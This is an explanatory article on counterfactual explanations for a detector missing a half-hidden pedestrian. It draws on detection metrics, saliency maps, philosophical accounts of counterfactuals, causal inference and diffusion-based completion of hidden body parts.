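# Counterfactual explanations for occluded objects: what a model would predict if hidden parts were visible

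## What is being asked when a detector misses a half-hidden pedestrian?

A counterfactual explanation of a single output from a machine-learning model states what the model would have output if its input had differed in a specific way. The idea works for loan applications, medical scans and street photographs. Photographs add a complication because objects can hide parts of one another, which is called occlusion, so the difference that matters may concern something the camera never recorded.

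In an invented example, a car's front camera photographs a person standing behind a parked car, visible only from the waist up. A detector is a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence score. Here it draws a box around the person, labels it "pedestrian" and scores it 0.31. The system keeps only boxes that score above 0.5, so the software that decides when to brake never receives this one. An engineer reviewing the photograph may well suspect that the score was low because the person's legs were hidden. To test this, the engineer would have to run the detector on an image of the same scene with the legs visible, which the camera did not capture.

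### How a score of 0.31 becomes a miss

A detector first produces many more candidate boxes, called proposals, than it finally reports. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, represent each proposal as a string of numbers: the corners of the box, an "objectness" score for the chance that the box contains any object (some detectors omit this), and a probability for each class. A detection threshold then removes low-scoring boxes, and non-maximum suppression removes boxes that heavily overlap a higher-scoring one.

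Whether a surviving box is correct depends on its overlap with a box that a human annotator drew. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{area}(A\cap B)}{\mathrm{area}(A\cup B)}$$

*Pedestrian Detection*, by Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, matches a detected box to an annotated person only if their overlap exceeds 0.5. It matches the highest-scoring boxes first and allows each person at most one box. An annotated person with no matching box counts as a false negative, or miss. *LFA* (2026), a study of detectors for automated driving, still uses the 0.5 cut-off.

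The protocol compares each detection with a box around the pedestrian's whole body, which annotators draw by estimating where the hidden parts lie. If that box is 60 pixels wide and 150 tall, and a detector perfectly boxes the visible upper half, the two boxes share 4,500 pixels and together cover 9,000. Their overlap is exactly 0.5. The rule requires more than 0.5, so the pedestrian would count as missed even though the detector boxed everything visible.

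Current detectors mostly avoid this trap. Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion for Free*, ran the detector YOLOv8x on KITTI, a collection of German street scenes, and found that the median predicted box was 99 to 100% as tall as the annotated one at every level of occlusion. (There is a tail: 15% of the boxes for largely occluded people came out more than a tenth too short.)

If the box is usually in the right place, the score is more likely to have caused the miss. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced misses to components inside two older detectors, using a collection of everyday photographs. The most common cause, accounting for about 58% of misses in one detector and 78% in the other, was a well-placed box whose class scores all fell below the threshold. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a system that spots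 drones with an event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness. Of its 15,215 misses, 10,285 were correctly placed boxes that scored too low. Only 302 had no overlapping candidate at all, and in every one of those the sensor had registered nothing inside the annotated box. Neither study concerns pedestrians behind cars, but they suggest that the invented example is an ordinary kind of miss. It is also a convenient kind, because the engineer can compare the 0.31 with the score of an edited image.

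Researchers rank detectors by adding up such cases. Recall is the share of annotated objects that found a matching box, and the miss rate is the rest:

$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{\text{misses}}{\text{matched objects}+\text{misses}}=1-\text{recall}$$

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object. Lowering the threshold tends to raise recall but let in more false boxes. Average precision summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted by moving down the list of boxes ranked by score. Mean average precision is the average of that area over the object classes. For pedestrians, Dollár and colleagues preferred to plot the miss rate against false boxes per image, reasoning that a car can tolerate only so many false alarms however crowded the street. Their summary number, the log-average miss rate, averages the miss rate at nine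 false-alarm levels, from one per hundred images to one per image.

Detectors do worse on occluded people by all of these measures. YOLOv8x missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians in the KITTI test and 3% of fully visible ones. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, collect results up to 2022, with log-average miss rates of 33 to 53% for people less than 65% visible, compared with 9 to 11% on the standard subset of more visible people. Occlusion usually hides the legs. Dollár and colleagues averaged some 54,000 occlusion patterns and found that the feet were most often covered and the head most often visible, presumably because most things that block the view stand on the ground.

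These rates don't explain why a detector missed the particular person behind the parked car. The occluded pedestrians in the KITTI test were also farther from the camera on average (16.9 metres against 13.2), so hidden body parts may not account for the whole gap between 27% and 3%. Averages can also hide individual failures, which is why *LFA* marks a video frame as an error if even one object in it is unmatched. And the rates cover only annotated objects, but nobody can ask why a detector missed a person without knowing that the person was there. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reviewed 600 KITTI images and found that the original labels lacked 41.5% of the objects in them.

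The threshold is also a choice. A working system needs one, although average precision does not, as *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting dangerous rip currents, notes. Feifel and colleagues looked for the threshold at which each of their 44 detectors missed the fewest nearby pedestrians, and it varied greatly even between training runs of the same design. So a flip from missed to detected depends partly on the threshold. If showing the legs raised the score from 0.31 to 0.48 (invented numbers again), the person would still be missed at a threshold of 0.5 but detected at 0.4. It seems wise to report both scores along with whether the result flipped.

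### From loans to legs

Most later work builds on a definition from a paper about law and data protection, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which was written with people subject to automated decisions in mind. For example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and explains that an income of £45,000 would have brought an offer. In general, a counterfactual explanation states that the model returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned score *p′* if those variables had taken other stated values while everything else stayed constant. The applicant does not need to know how the model works. Wachter and colleagues state explicitly that such an explanation describes how the output depends on outside facts, and they contrast it with attempts to convey the model's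 internal logic.

In the street scene, *p* is 0.31, the variable is whether the legs show, and *p′* is whatever the detector returns for the altered picture. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which explains detectors of faked video, gives the same idea in the notation of causal inference:

$$P(Y_{X=x'}=y \mid E=e)$$

The question is how likely the result *y* would be if *X* were set to *x′*, given the observed facts *e*. Here *e* includes the real photograph and the miss, *X* is the visibility of the legs, and *Y* is the outcome, detected or missed.

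Keeping everything else constant is difficult in an image. Income is a single field in a loan application, so it can be changed without altering the other fields. Revealing a pedestrian's hidden legs means replacing a few thousand pixels that currently show the side of a car. Wachter and colleagues doubted that their method was ready for photographs, noting that barely perceptible changes can alter a classifier's answer. They wanted a better account of what makes an image realistic before anyone relied on counterfactuals for images.

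### Why a heat map cannot show the legs

Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, pass on a list of questions that an explanation might answer. These include what the main factors in a decision were and whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision. Heat maps, probably the most familiar kind of explanation for vision models, address the first question by colouring each pixel according to its influence on the output.

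D-RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, makes such maps for detectors by covering the image at random and recording what happens. The user first picks a target, a box with a class label. The program then generates masks, typically 5,000 of them. Each begins as a coarse 16-by-16 grid whose cells are open or closed with equal probability, and the program enlarges it smoothly to cover the image and shifts it by a random amount. Multiplying the photograph by a mask darkens the closed areas. The detector runs on every darkened copy, and for each copy the program looks for the proposal *j* that most resembles the target *t*:

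$$s(t,j)=\mathrm{IoU}(L_t,L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert}\cdot O_j$$

*L* stands for the box, *P* for the class probabilities and *O* for objectness. Because the formula multiplies these terms, a proposal has to score high on all of them to count as similar. The highest similarity among a copy's proposals becomes the weight of its mask, and the heat map is the weighted sum of all the masks. A pixel is hot if the detector tended to produce something like the target when that pixel was uncovered.

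D-RISE can also map a miss, because its target need not be a box that the detector produced. This is an advantage over methods that trace influence backwards from an output, which have no output to start from when the detector misses an object. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) observe in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* that missed pedestrians are failures that come with no warning. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a backpack that the detector missed. The map highlighted the straps, which suggests that the detector was responding to them even though no backpack appeared in its final list.

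For the person behind the parked car, the same procedure would probably highlight the head and shoulders, since the D-RISE maps for people, averaged over many detections, had their highest values on the upper body. It could never highlight the hidden legs. A mask multiplies recorded pixel values by a number between 0 and 1, so it can darken the car's door but cannot replace it with legs. The door's value on the map reflects how the output changes when the mask darkens the door. A low value there is compatible both with the legs being decisive and with their making no difference.

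Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Missing?* that this family of methods, by construction, "highlight only features present in the input." They study a different kind of absence, in which the lack of a feature raises a model's score. A classifier may, for instance, favour "Irish setter" partly because the snout of another breed is missing. We would expect the reverse with the pedestrian, since showing the legs ought to add evidence for a person. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) is closer to the street scene, as it deals with scans on which a classifier found no tumour. Covering parts of a scan helps to locate a tumour that the classifier reported, but it is less informative when the classifier reported none, so the method constructs an altered scan instead.

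### Hiding what is visible, showing what is hidden

A heat map answers a kind of counterfactual question. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) ask which parts of the image would most change the classifier's decision if it had not seen them. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) treats a large group of methods as variations on this idea and calls them "removal-based explanations". The engineer therefore has to distinguish how the score would change if a visible part disappeared from how it would change if a hidden part appeared.

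Even hiding part of an image requires inventing something to put in its place. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) lists the usual choices: a fixed value such as grey, values drawn from the whole dataset, or values drawn to fit the rest of the image. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) object that blurring or greying out a region often produces unrealistic pictures, and they fill it with generated background instead.

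That can make revealing look like the same operation run backwards, and on paper the two are close. Write *f* for the detector's score, *x* for the photograph, *v* for everything in it outside the region under study, and *b* or *l* for generated content that fills the region:

$$\text{hiding: } f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{b}\,[f(v,b)]\qquad\text{revealing: } \mathbb{E}_{l\mid v}\,[f(v,l)]-f(x)$$

(The symbol 𝔼 means an average over possible fillings.) To hide a torso that is visible in *x*, the filling only has to remove information. Hidden legs appear only in the filling *l*, so when we reveal them, the filling is itself the evidence being tested. The visible half of the body limits the options for size, position and perhaps clothing, but the person could still be standing or striding, in jeans or a long skirt, or on crutches, and each version might get a different score. Image generators can produce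 these versions by inpainting or by completing the hidden object, but they cannot determine which one is true.

Hiding experiments do not solve this problem. If covering the torso cuts the score from 0.31 to 0.05 (also invented numbers), the torso mattered, but we still don't know how seeing the legs would change the score. An engineer could also take a fully visible pedestrian from another photograph and cover the legs. That comparison would use a real body, but it would be a different person's, on a different street. Such evidence is useful for finding general tendencies. For example, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that detection suffers when low, wide obstacles like vehicles leave only the upper body visible.

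The hidden legs are available only in simulation, because a simulator stores the whole body, while a photograph of a real street records only what the camera could see. Onyenweaku and colleagues took scenes from the driving simulator CARLA and rendered them again without the objects in front, to measure how much of each of 3,293 pedestrians was visible. An engineer could use the same method to run a detector on the true legs.

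The engineer's test is a specified edit: a person decides in advance what to change, here the visibility of the legs, and then measures the effect, which may be nil. Much of the literature has a searched edit in mind. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) gives the standard question as "What minimal change to the input features would change the model's prediction?", and there an algorithm does the looking. Wachter and colleagues set the search up as

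$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

where the first term pulls the output towards a desired value *y′*, the second penalises distance from the original input, and raising λ makes the first term count for more. A successful search ends in a changed prediction by design, and nothing in the formula mentions legs. Some methods fall in between. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) the region is fixed, and the algorithm finds content for it that changes the answer, for example from "zebra" to "sorrel", a kind of horse. Given the area in front of the hidden legs, such a method would fill it with whatever lifts the score past 0.5. That might be a convincing pair of legs, or it might be a texture that no human body has.

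## What has to be true for "it would have been detected" to be true?

Suppose the engineer obtains an edited photograph in which the person's legs show, and the detector now gives the person a score of 0.80 (invented, like every other score for this street). The test establishes only how the detector responds to one array of pixels. The engineer would naturally report a stronger claim, "if the legs had been visible, the pedestrian would have been detected". That sentence describes a street that never existed, and philosophers disagree about what makes such a sentence true.

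### The nearest street

The most popular account among philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), compares possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have been. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed its best-known versions in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Zucchi, in *Minimal change conditionals*, quotes Stalnaker's first formulation: take a world in which the if-clause is true and which "otherwise differs minimally from the actual world", and see whether the main clause is true there. Lewis allowed several worlds to be equally near. Writing *A* > *C* for "if *A* were the case, *C* would be the case", the usual simplified rule is

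$$A > C \text{ is true} \iff C \text{ is true in every nearest world where } A \text{ is true}$$

In the street scene, *A* is "the legs are visible" and *C* is "the detector finds the person". A street without the parked car and with the same person in the same spot is fairly near. A street where the person also wears a reflective vest is farther away, so it doesn't matter how well the detector would do there. The rule also explains why adding detail to *A* can reverse the answer. It could be true that the detector would have found the person if the car were gone, but false that it would have if the lens were also fogged.

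Nearness can't simply mean overall resemblance. Kit Fine made the point with a story in which President Nixon has a button that launches nuclear missiles and never presses it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world destroyed by nuclear war. The street example has the same problem. The actual score was 0.31, and the car's software never registered the pedestrian. A world where the legs are visible but a freak fault keeps the score at 0.31 matches everything that happened afterwards. Overall resemblance might therefore make it the nearest world, and the engineer's sentence would be false only because of that imagined fault.

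Lewis replied with a ranking. The first priority is to avoid large violations of natural law, the second is to keep as much of history as possible exactly as it was, and the third is to avoid small violations. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. For the street, this means keeping everything as it was until just before the photograph, removing the car, and letting light, lens and detector work as usual.

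Even the ranking has counterexamples. If you decline to bet on a coin and it lands heads, it seems true that you would have won had you bet on heads, although this assumes that the toss, which came after your decision, would have landed the same way. Lewis admitted he did not know what to make of such cases. Photographs raise a small version of the same puzzle, because the random noise in the camera's sensor arises after the imagined removal of the car. Most engineers would keep that noise the same, and the causal method described below does so explicitly.

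### Several ways to show a pair of legs

"If the legs had been visible" doesn't specify how they came to be visible. Context often settles such questions. In an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, Caesar is in command during the Korean War. He would have used the atom bomb if we are discussing his ruthlessness, or catapults if we are discussing his weapons. In the street, the legs could have become visible in at least four ways, each of which would lead to a different photograph.

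| Change to the scene | What the camera would record | What the original photograph leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The car is absent | The legs, plus the road and wall behind the car; no shadow or reflections from the car | The pose and clothing below the waist, and whatever else the car hid |
| The car is lower | Some of the legs, above a different bonnet or roof | How much lower the car is, and what it looks like |
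| The person steps out from behind the car | A whole figure in a new place, probably with the car beside or behind it | Where the person stops, and in what pose |
| The camera is farther to one side | The same street from another angle, with nearby objects shifted most | The legs, and every surface that faced away from the first camera |

The differences can easily affect a detector. Someone who moves from 16 metres away to 14 becomes about 14% taller in the image, so a higher score might owe something to size. (Separating such influences takes control images, which come later.)

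Lewis asked how long a one-inch line would be if it were longer than an inch, and the lower car raises the same problem. For any longer line, another exceeds an inch by less and therefore seems nearer to the actual line, so no possible world is nearest. Likewise, for any car low enough to expose some leg, a slightly taller one would expose slightly less. If we take "the smallest change" literally, the image would show only a sliver of thigh. Stalnaker answered that minute differences don't count in most contexts. That seems right for conversation, but an engineer can avoid the problem by stating how much of the legs the edited image shows.

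Reporting every version of a counterfactual after testing only one is also risky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* discusses sentences with "or" in the if-clause. People told that a light would be on if either the left or the right switch were up normally infer that the left switch alone would be enough. Lewis and Stalnaker's semantics does not make this inference valid in general, and it has well-known exceptions. Still, readers told that the detector would have found the person "if the car had been absent or lower" will tend to expect success in both cases. An engineer who tested only the absent car should therefore report only that case.

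The answer also depends on why the car would be absent. Perhaps the person was standing there to unlock it, and without a car would have been at home. Philosophers call this a backtracking reading, because it revises the past to make the if-clause come about naturally. The encyclopedia's example is a friend sitting on the edge of a roof. It seems reasonable to say that if the friend jumped, the fall would be fatal, but also that the friend, who is not suicidal, would only have jumped with a net in place. The engineer needs the non-backtracking reading, in which the car is gone but the person is still there, because the backtracking one removes the pedestrian whose detection is in question.

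### Changing the street and changing the picture

There is a fifth option, which is to leave the car where it is and paint legs over its door. This changes the picture without changing the street. The difference is easiest to see in a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that specify how each depends on others. The relevant chain is short:

$$\text{arrangement of the street}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{image}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{detector's score}$$

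To evaluate an "if" in such a model, one cuts the arrows leading into the variable named in the if-clause, sets that variable to its new value and recomputes everything downstream. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this interventionist semantics. Removing the car intervenes on the arrangement, so the image has to be recomputed with its new background and without the car's shadow. Painting in legs intervenes only on the image, and the new picture need not match any possible street. Here it would show a person standing beyond the car with legs that pass in front of it.

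The engineer can be certain of the score each edit produces, because checking it only requires running the detector. Most counterfactual claims are harder to check because, as Stalnaker (1968) wrote, "the investigator can gather evidence only in the actual world". The detector is part of the actual world and will accept any image. But the engineer cannot check whether the camera would have recorded either edited image had the car not been there.

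The engineer's sentence therefore depends on two others: if the car had been absent, the camera would have recorded image *x′*, and if the camera had recorded *x′*, the detector would have found the person. But in Lewis and Stalnaker's semantics, *A* > *B* and *B* > *C* do not entail *A* > *C*. Stalnaker's counterexample concerned J. Edgar Hoover, the fiercely anti-communist head of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist, and if he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. It doesn't follow that if he had been born a Russian, he would have been a traitor.

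A weaker form of the inference is valid. It adds the car's absence to the second premise, which becomes "if the car had been absent *and* the camera had recorded *x′*, the detector would have found the person." For a detector that receives only a single image, the original and revised premises are equivalent, since the car can affect the score only through the pixels. They differ for a system that also uses earlier frames or a laser scanner, because the car's absence would have changed those inputs too, and editing the photograph doesn't change them.

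### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) adapted it to images made by neural networks. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) still uses it as the framework with newer image generators.

The first step is abduction, which means inferring the state of the world from what was observed. For the person behind the car, the size of the visible head and shoulders suggests their height, the angle of the shoulders suggests whether they are walking or standing, and a suit jacket makes suit trousers likely. The photograph also fixes the light, the weather and the camera's settings, but it leaves the legs uncertain, so the result is a range of possible legs, some more likely than others.

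The second step, action, sets the car's presence to "absent", regardless of why the car was there, and changes nothing else directly.

The third step, prediction, starts from the inferred state. For each possible pair of legs, a program computes the image the camera would have recorded and runs the detector on it. Pawlowski and colleagues point out that variables that don't depend on the change need not be recomputed. For example, a street sign on the far pavement can be copied from the original photograph if the car neither hid it nor cast a shadow on it.

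Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *Causal Generative Explainers Using Counterfactual Inference*, give a compact formula for the same steps, which they apply to handwritten digits:

$$x' = G\big(E(x,a),\,a'\big)$$

In the abduction step, an encoder *E* takes the image *x* and its known attributes *a*, such as the thickness of the pen stroke, and recovers whatever the attributes leave out, which for a digit is roughly the writer's style. The action step replaces *a* with *a′*. In the prediction step, the generator *G* draws a digit in the same style with a thicker stroke.

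Counterfactuals are easier to compute for a picture of a digit than for a street scene, because the whole digit is visible. Pawlowski and colleagues assume that no variables are missing when they compute a counterfactual, and some of their models can recover the unobserved factors exactly by inverting an equation. Exact recovery isn't possible when a person's legs are hidden, because many different pairs of legs are consistent with the visible half of the body.

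It is tempting to skip the first step and ask a generator for a street with a fully visible pedestrian. That would answer a question about pedestrians in general. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, studied this mistake in driving world models, which are systems that generate video of what a car's camera will see next. A user gives such a model the first part of a recorded drive and an alternative manoeuvre, and people often treat the resulting video as what would have happened. But the model never receives the rest of the recording. If another car later emerged from a side street, the model has no reason to include it. Writing *w* for the state of the world, *H* for the early part of the recording, *F*⁺ for the rest, *a′* for the alternative manoeuvre and *Y* for the video, the two calculations are

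$$\text{prediction: }\int p(Y\mid w,a')\,p(w\mid H)\,dw \qquad \text{counterfactual: }\int p(Y\mid w,a')\,p(w\mid H,F^+)\,dw$$

Only the second uses everything that was observed to work out which world this was.

Zhang and colleagues measured the difference in the CARLA simulator, where they could replay the same traffic with a different manoeuvre and record the true outcome. They scored videos from 0, for a street in which the event never happened, to 1, for the true replay. Over 186 cases, the usual procedure averaged 0.38 with one model and 0.31 with another. When they instead reconstructed the recorded scene in three dimensions, moved it into the new camera view and let the same models fill only the gaps, the averages rose to 0.70 and 0.67. Only ten cases involved pedestrians crossing, too few to analyse separately. They also studied about a second of driving, with other road users following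 a fixed script, so the results don't cover people who react to the change.

The moved camera in the table above is almost exactly their problem. They note that the recording doesn't determine what is behind an occluder, and any completion that fits the evidence is admissible. More evidence helps, though. If the person walks out from behind the car two seconds later, the video shows the trousers and shoes, and the engineer should use those frames in the first step even though the detector had not yet received them when it missed the person.

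*World Models* (2026), a survey of systems of this type, states that the factual and counterfactual runs must share the same inferred hidden state and differ only in the intervention. For the pedestrian, each generated pair of legs must belong to a possible version of the *original* street, in which the car hides them. A completion that gives the person a different coat fails this condition.

### When 40 completions out of 100 pass

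With its weights fixed, a detector usually returns the same score whenever it receives the same image. Any uncertainty about the edited street therefore comes from the hidden contents. Fix one change to the scene, say the absence of the car. Let *v* be the visible evidence, *h* the hidden contents, *f*(*v*, *h*) the score the person receives once *h* is exposed, and τ the detection threshold. The probability of detection is the share of plausible hidden contents for which the score passes the threshold:

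$$P(\text{detected}\mid v)=\int \mathbf{1}\big[f(v,h)>\tau\big]\,p(h\mid v)\,dh\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(v,h_i)>\tau\big]$$

The symbol **1** equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. On the right, *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are completions that a generative model has sampled in proportion to their plausibility, so the calculation only involves counting those that meet the condition.

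Suppose the engineer generates 100 completions of the person behind the car. In 40 of them the detector returns 0.95, and in the other 60 it returns 0.35. (These numbers are invented too. Perhaps the legs are apart in the first group and merge into a long dark coat in the second.) The mean score is

$$0.4\times0.95+0.6\times0.35=0.59$$

which is above the threshold of 0.5. Yet the detector still misses the person in 60 of the 100 images, so the probability of detection is 0.40. No completion scored anywhere near 0.59. The mean can also mislead in the other direction: 60 completions at 0.55 and 40 at 0.15 average 0.39, although most of them pass.

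Averaging is a reasonable way to study how a model's scores respond to an attribute. Taylor-Melanson and colleagues estimate the importance of attributes such as stroke thickness by averaging the model's output over four generated digits that share the attribute. But those digits come from the generator's whole range of styles, so the result describes the attribute in general. To judge whether one particular person would have been detected, we need to generate completions of that person and count how many the model detects.

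A single random completion would have been worse than the mean, because the engineer would have had a 40% chance of concluding that visible legs solve the problem and a 60% chance of concluding that they don't, and nothing in the result would have shown that either conclusion was uncertain. Even with 100 completions, a 95% interval around the 40% runs from roughly 30% to 50%. That interval covers only sampling error and assumes that the generator produces each kind of leg about as often as it should.

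Sampling many alternatives is also common outside image work. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain a self-driving car's manoeuvre by rolling a simulation back to just before it and running the traffic forward many times. They rank possible causes by how strongly each correlates with the manoeuvre across the runs. They build on a psychological model that assumes people also sample alternatives that are not too different from what happened.

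With the car removed, "would have been detected" is either true or false, because the person had one pair of legs in one pose, the nearest possible streets without the car keep them, and the detector is deterministic. The engineer is 40% confident that it is true. That evidence doesn't support "would have been detected" or even "would probably have been detected", but it does support "would probably still have been missed". "Might have been detected" is also true in Stalnaker's sense of "might", which expresses what the speaker cannot rule out.

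The answer changes if the person steps out from behind the car. No fact settles where each foot would have landed, so many possible streets may be equally near, some with a detection and some without. Suppose the split is also 40 to 60. By Lewis's rule, "would have been detected" is then false because the person is missed in some of the nearest streets, and "would have been missed" is false because the person is detected in others. "Might have been detected" is true, since Lewis took "might" to mean that "would not" is false.

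Stalnaker rejected the view that both "would" sentences could be false. The standard example asks whether, if the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian or Verdi would have been French. Lewis said both claims were false. Stalnaker held that our notion of nearness is vague and that each way of making it precise makes one of them true, though it is indeterminate which. How people talk about chance gives him some support. Asked how likely it is that a fair coin, never flipped, would have landed heads if flipped, most people answer 50%, which is odd if the "would" sentence is simply false. Whoever is right, reporting "40 of 100 completions" gives readers more information than any of the verbs does.

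It is also unclear how high the share must be before "would" is acceptable. For sentences about objective chance, Hannes Leitgeb accepts a sufficiently high probability, while Alan Hájek requires a probability of one and concludes that most ordinary counterfactuals are false. Leitgeb's view fits everyday speech better, but it allows two counterfactuals to be true when their conjunction is not. Suppose 85% is enough, and two people behind two parked cars would each have a 90% probability of being detected if the cars were gone. Then it is true of each person that they would have been detected. But if the two detections are independent, the probability of detecting both people is only 81%, so it is not true that both would have been detected.

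The 40% in the street reflects ignorance about the legs rather than a chance in nature, so an older proposal by Ernest Adams may suit it better. He tied how assertable a counterfactual is to how confident the speaker was in the conditional before learning that its if-clause was false. He did not think conditionals had truth conditions.

The answer also depends on the detection threshold, as it does for any flip. At a threshold of 0.33, all 100 completions would pass, and the engineer could write "would have been detected" with no caveat except the quality of the completions.

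### Even if the legs had been visible

In 60 of the 100 images, showing the legs raises the score from 0.31 to 0.35, and the detector still misses the person. Each of these images illustrates a semifactual, a statement that the outcome would have stayed the same even if the input had differed in a stated way. The engineer could say "even if the legs had been visible, the detector would still have missed the person" without qualification only if the score had stayed below the threshold in all 100 images. This is the same standard as for the "would" sentence, with the result reversed. Because the score stayed below the threshold in only 60, the engineer should say the detector would "probably" still have missed the person.

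Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, trace such explanations from philosophy in the 1940s through psychology to machine learning. They describe an experiment by Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne about a man who has an allergic reaction to an ingredient in an ice-cream sundae. Some people considered that he would have been fine if only he had chosen something else, while others considered that he would still have reacted even if he had chosen the banana split, which contained the same ingredient. The "even if" version led people to judge his choice of dessert as less of a cause of the reaction. Similarly, an engineer who reads that the detector would have missed the person even if the legs had been visible is likely to look for another cause of the failure.

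Sometimes the right response is that the detector would still have missed the object even if more of it had been visible. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) gives the example of someone refused a loan of $70,000 who learns that even a request for $10,000 would have failed. This suggests that the amount was not the main obstacle, and the applicant may start to wonder about their credit score. A good semifactual typically changes one feature as far as possible without altering the outcome, so a miss with the whole body exposed is more informative than a miss with the car lowered by a few centimetres. The changed case must also be plausible and otherwise stay close to the original, so a blurred or misshapen completion that the detector misses doesn't count.

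Their main proposal is to name the other feature. As the loan amount rises, it counts less in the applicant's favour, while a good credit score, though unchanged, counts for more and keeps the application accepted. They found this pattern in 89% of roughly 10,000 of the best semifactuals produced by eight existing methods. All of that data came in tables with a column for each feature. For a photograph, somebody first has to decide what the other features are, perhaps the darkness of the coat or the person's distance from the camera.

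A change can have a considerable effect without changing the outcome, as in the earlier example of a rise from 0.31 to 0.48. Features can also work together. Suppose it is dusk, and making the legs visible gives 0.42, brightening the scene gives 0.44, and doing both gives 0.71 (these numbers are also invented). The detector would then have missed the person even if the legs had been visible, and would also have missed them in better light. Someone who dismissed each feature on those grounds would dismiss both, even though the two changes together are enough for a detection. Aryal and Keane's earlier survey guards against this by requiring that the unchanged outcome not depend on subtle interactions with other variables. To check that here, the engineer would have to test the legs and the light together as well as separately.

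## How are the hidden parts of an object generated?

To count how often the detector finds the person behind the parked car, the engineer first needs pictures of that person with the legs drawn in. Researchers call making such pictures "amodal completion" or "de-occlusion". A program takes a photograph and an outline of an object's visible part and returns a picture of the whole object. *GraspHOI* (2026), a method for reconstructing people and the things they hold, treats completion from a single view as a guess at a plausible continuation. Most recent methods make that guess with a diffusion model.

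### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model is a neural network that has learned to remove noise from images. In training, a program mixes an image $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step *t* rises, so the highest steps leave almost pure noise. The network receives the noisy image, the step number and any extra information *c*, such as a caption. Training then reduces the average error of its noise estimate $\epsilon_\theta$:

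$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

The program makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little of the estimated noise at a time, commonly over about 50 steps. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so one photograph can yield 100 completions.

Stable Diffusion, the openly available model behind nearly all the methods below, works on a compressed image. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells, so a pedestrian 150 pixels tall spans about 19 cells. Compression degrades small details, so several methods first crop the photograph around the object.

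The inpainting version of the model also receives a photograph with one region blanked out and a mask marking that region. It fills the gap with something that fits the surroundings and the caption. Nothing in this set-up specifies which object the missing piece belongs to.

### Why plain inpainting may repair the car

In the street scene, the region to fill is the part of the car that hides the legs. Much of the area around it is also car, so filling it with more car door would match the surroundings.

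In *Object-level Scene Deocclusion*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried three ways of using Stable Diffusion to complete a photographed album partly hidden behind a teddy bear. When they had the model fill only the album's hidden part, it completed the bear instead. They then painted the bear grey before filling the same area, but the grey affected the result and the album remained incomplete. Finally, they let the model fill the bear's whole area, and it invented a new object there. Each time, they supplied the true outline of the album's hidden part, which an engineer wouldn't have. If a car hid part of an object in a street scene, the equivalent failures would be a completed car door, a greyish smear, and perhaps an invented motorcycle. They show examples but give no success rates, though they found that the third method worked best of the three in most scenes.

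Hidden parts are harder to generate when the objects involved often appear together. In *Amodal Completion via Progressive Mixed Context Diffusion*, Xu, Zhang and Shi (2023) describe erasing a hand that holds a cup and having the model draw a different hand in its place, because photographs rarely show floating cups. Even a leftover shadow can lead the model to draw something that would cast it.

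Inpainting goes wrong partly because the area it has to fill is too large. Yun and Yang (2026) tested this in *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion*, using COCO-A, a set of everyday photographs in which annotators traced each object's full outline, including the parts they couldn't see. The score is intersection over union, as for boxes, but computed on outlines and averaged over objects. Plain inpainting scored 74.8% when it filled the whole area of whatever stood in front. It scored 85.6% when a model that handles both images and text first estimated the object's full extent and the program filled only the part of that area inside the estimate.

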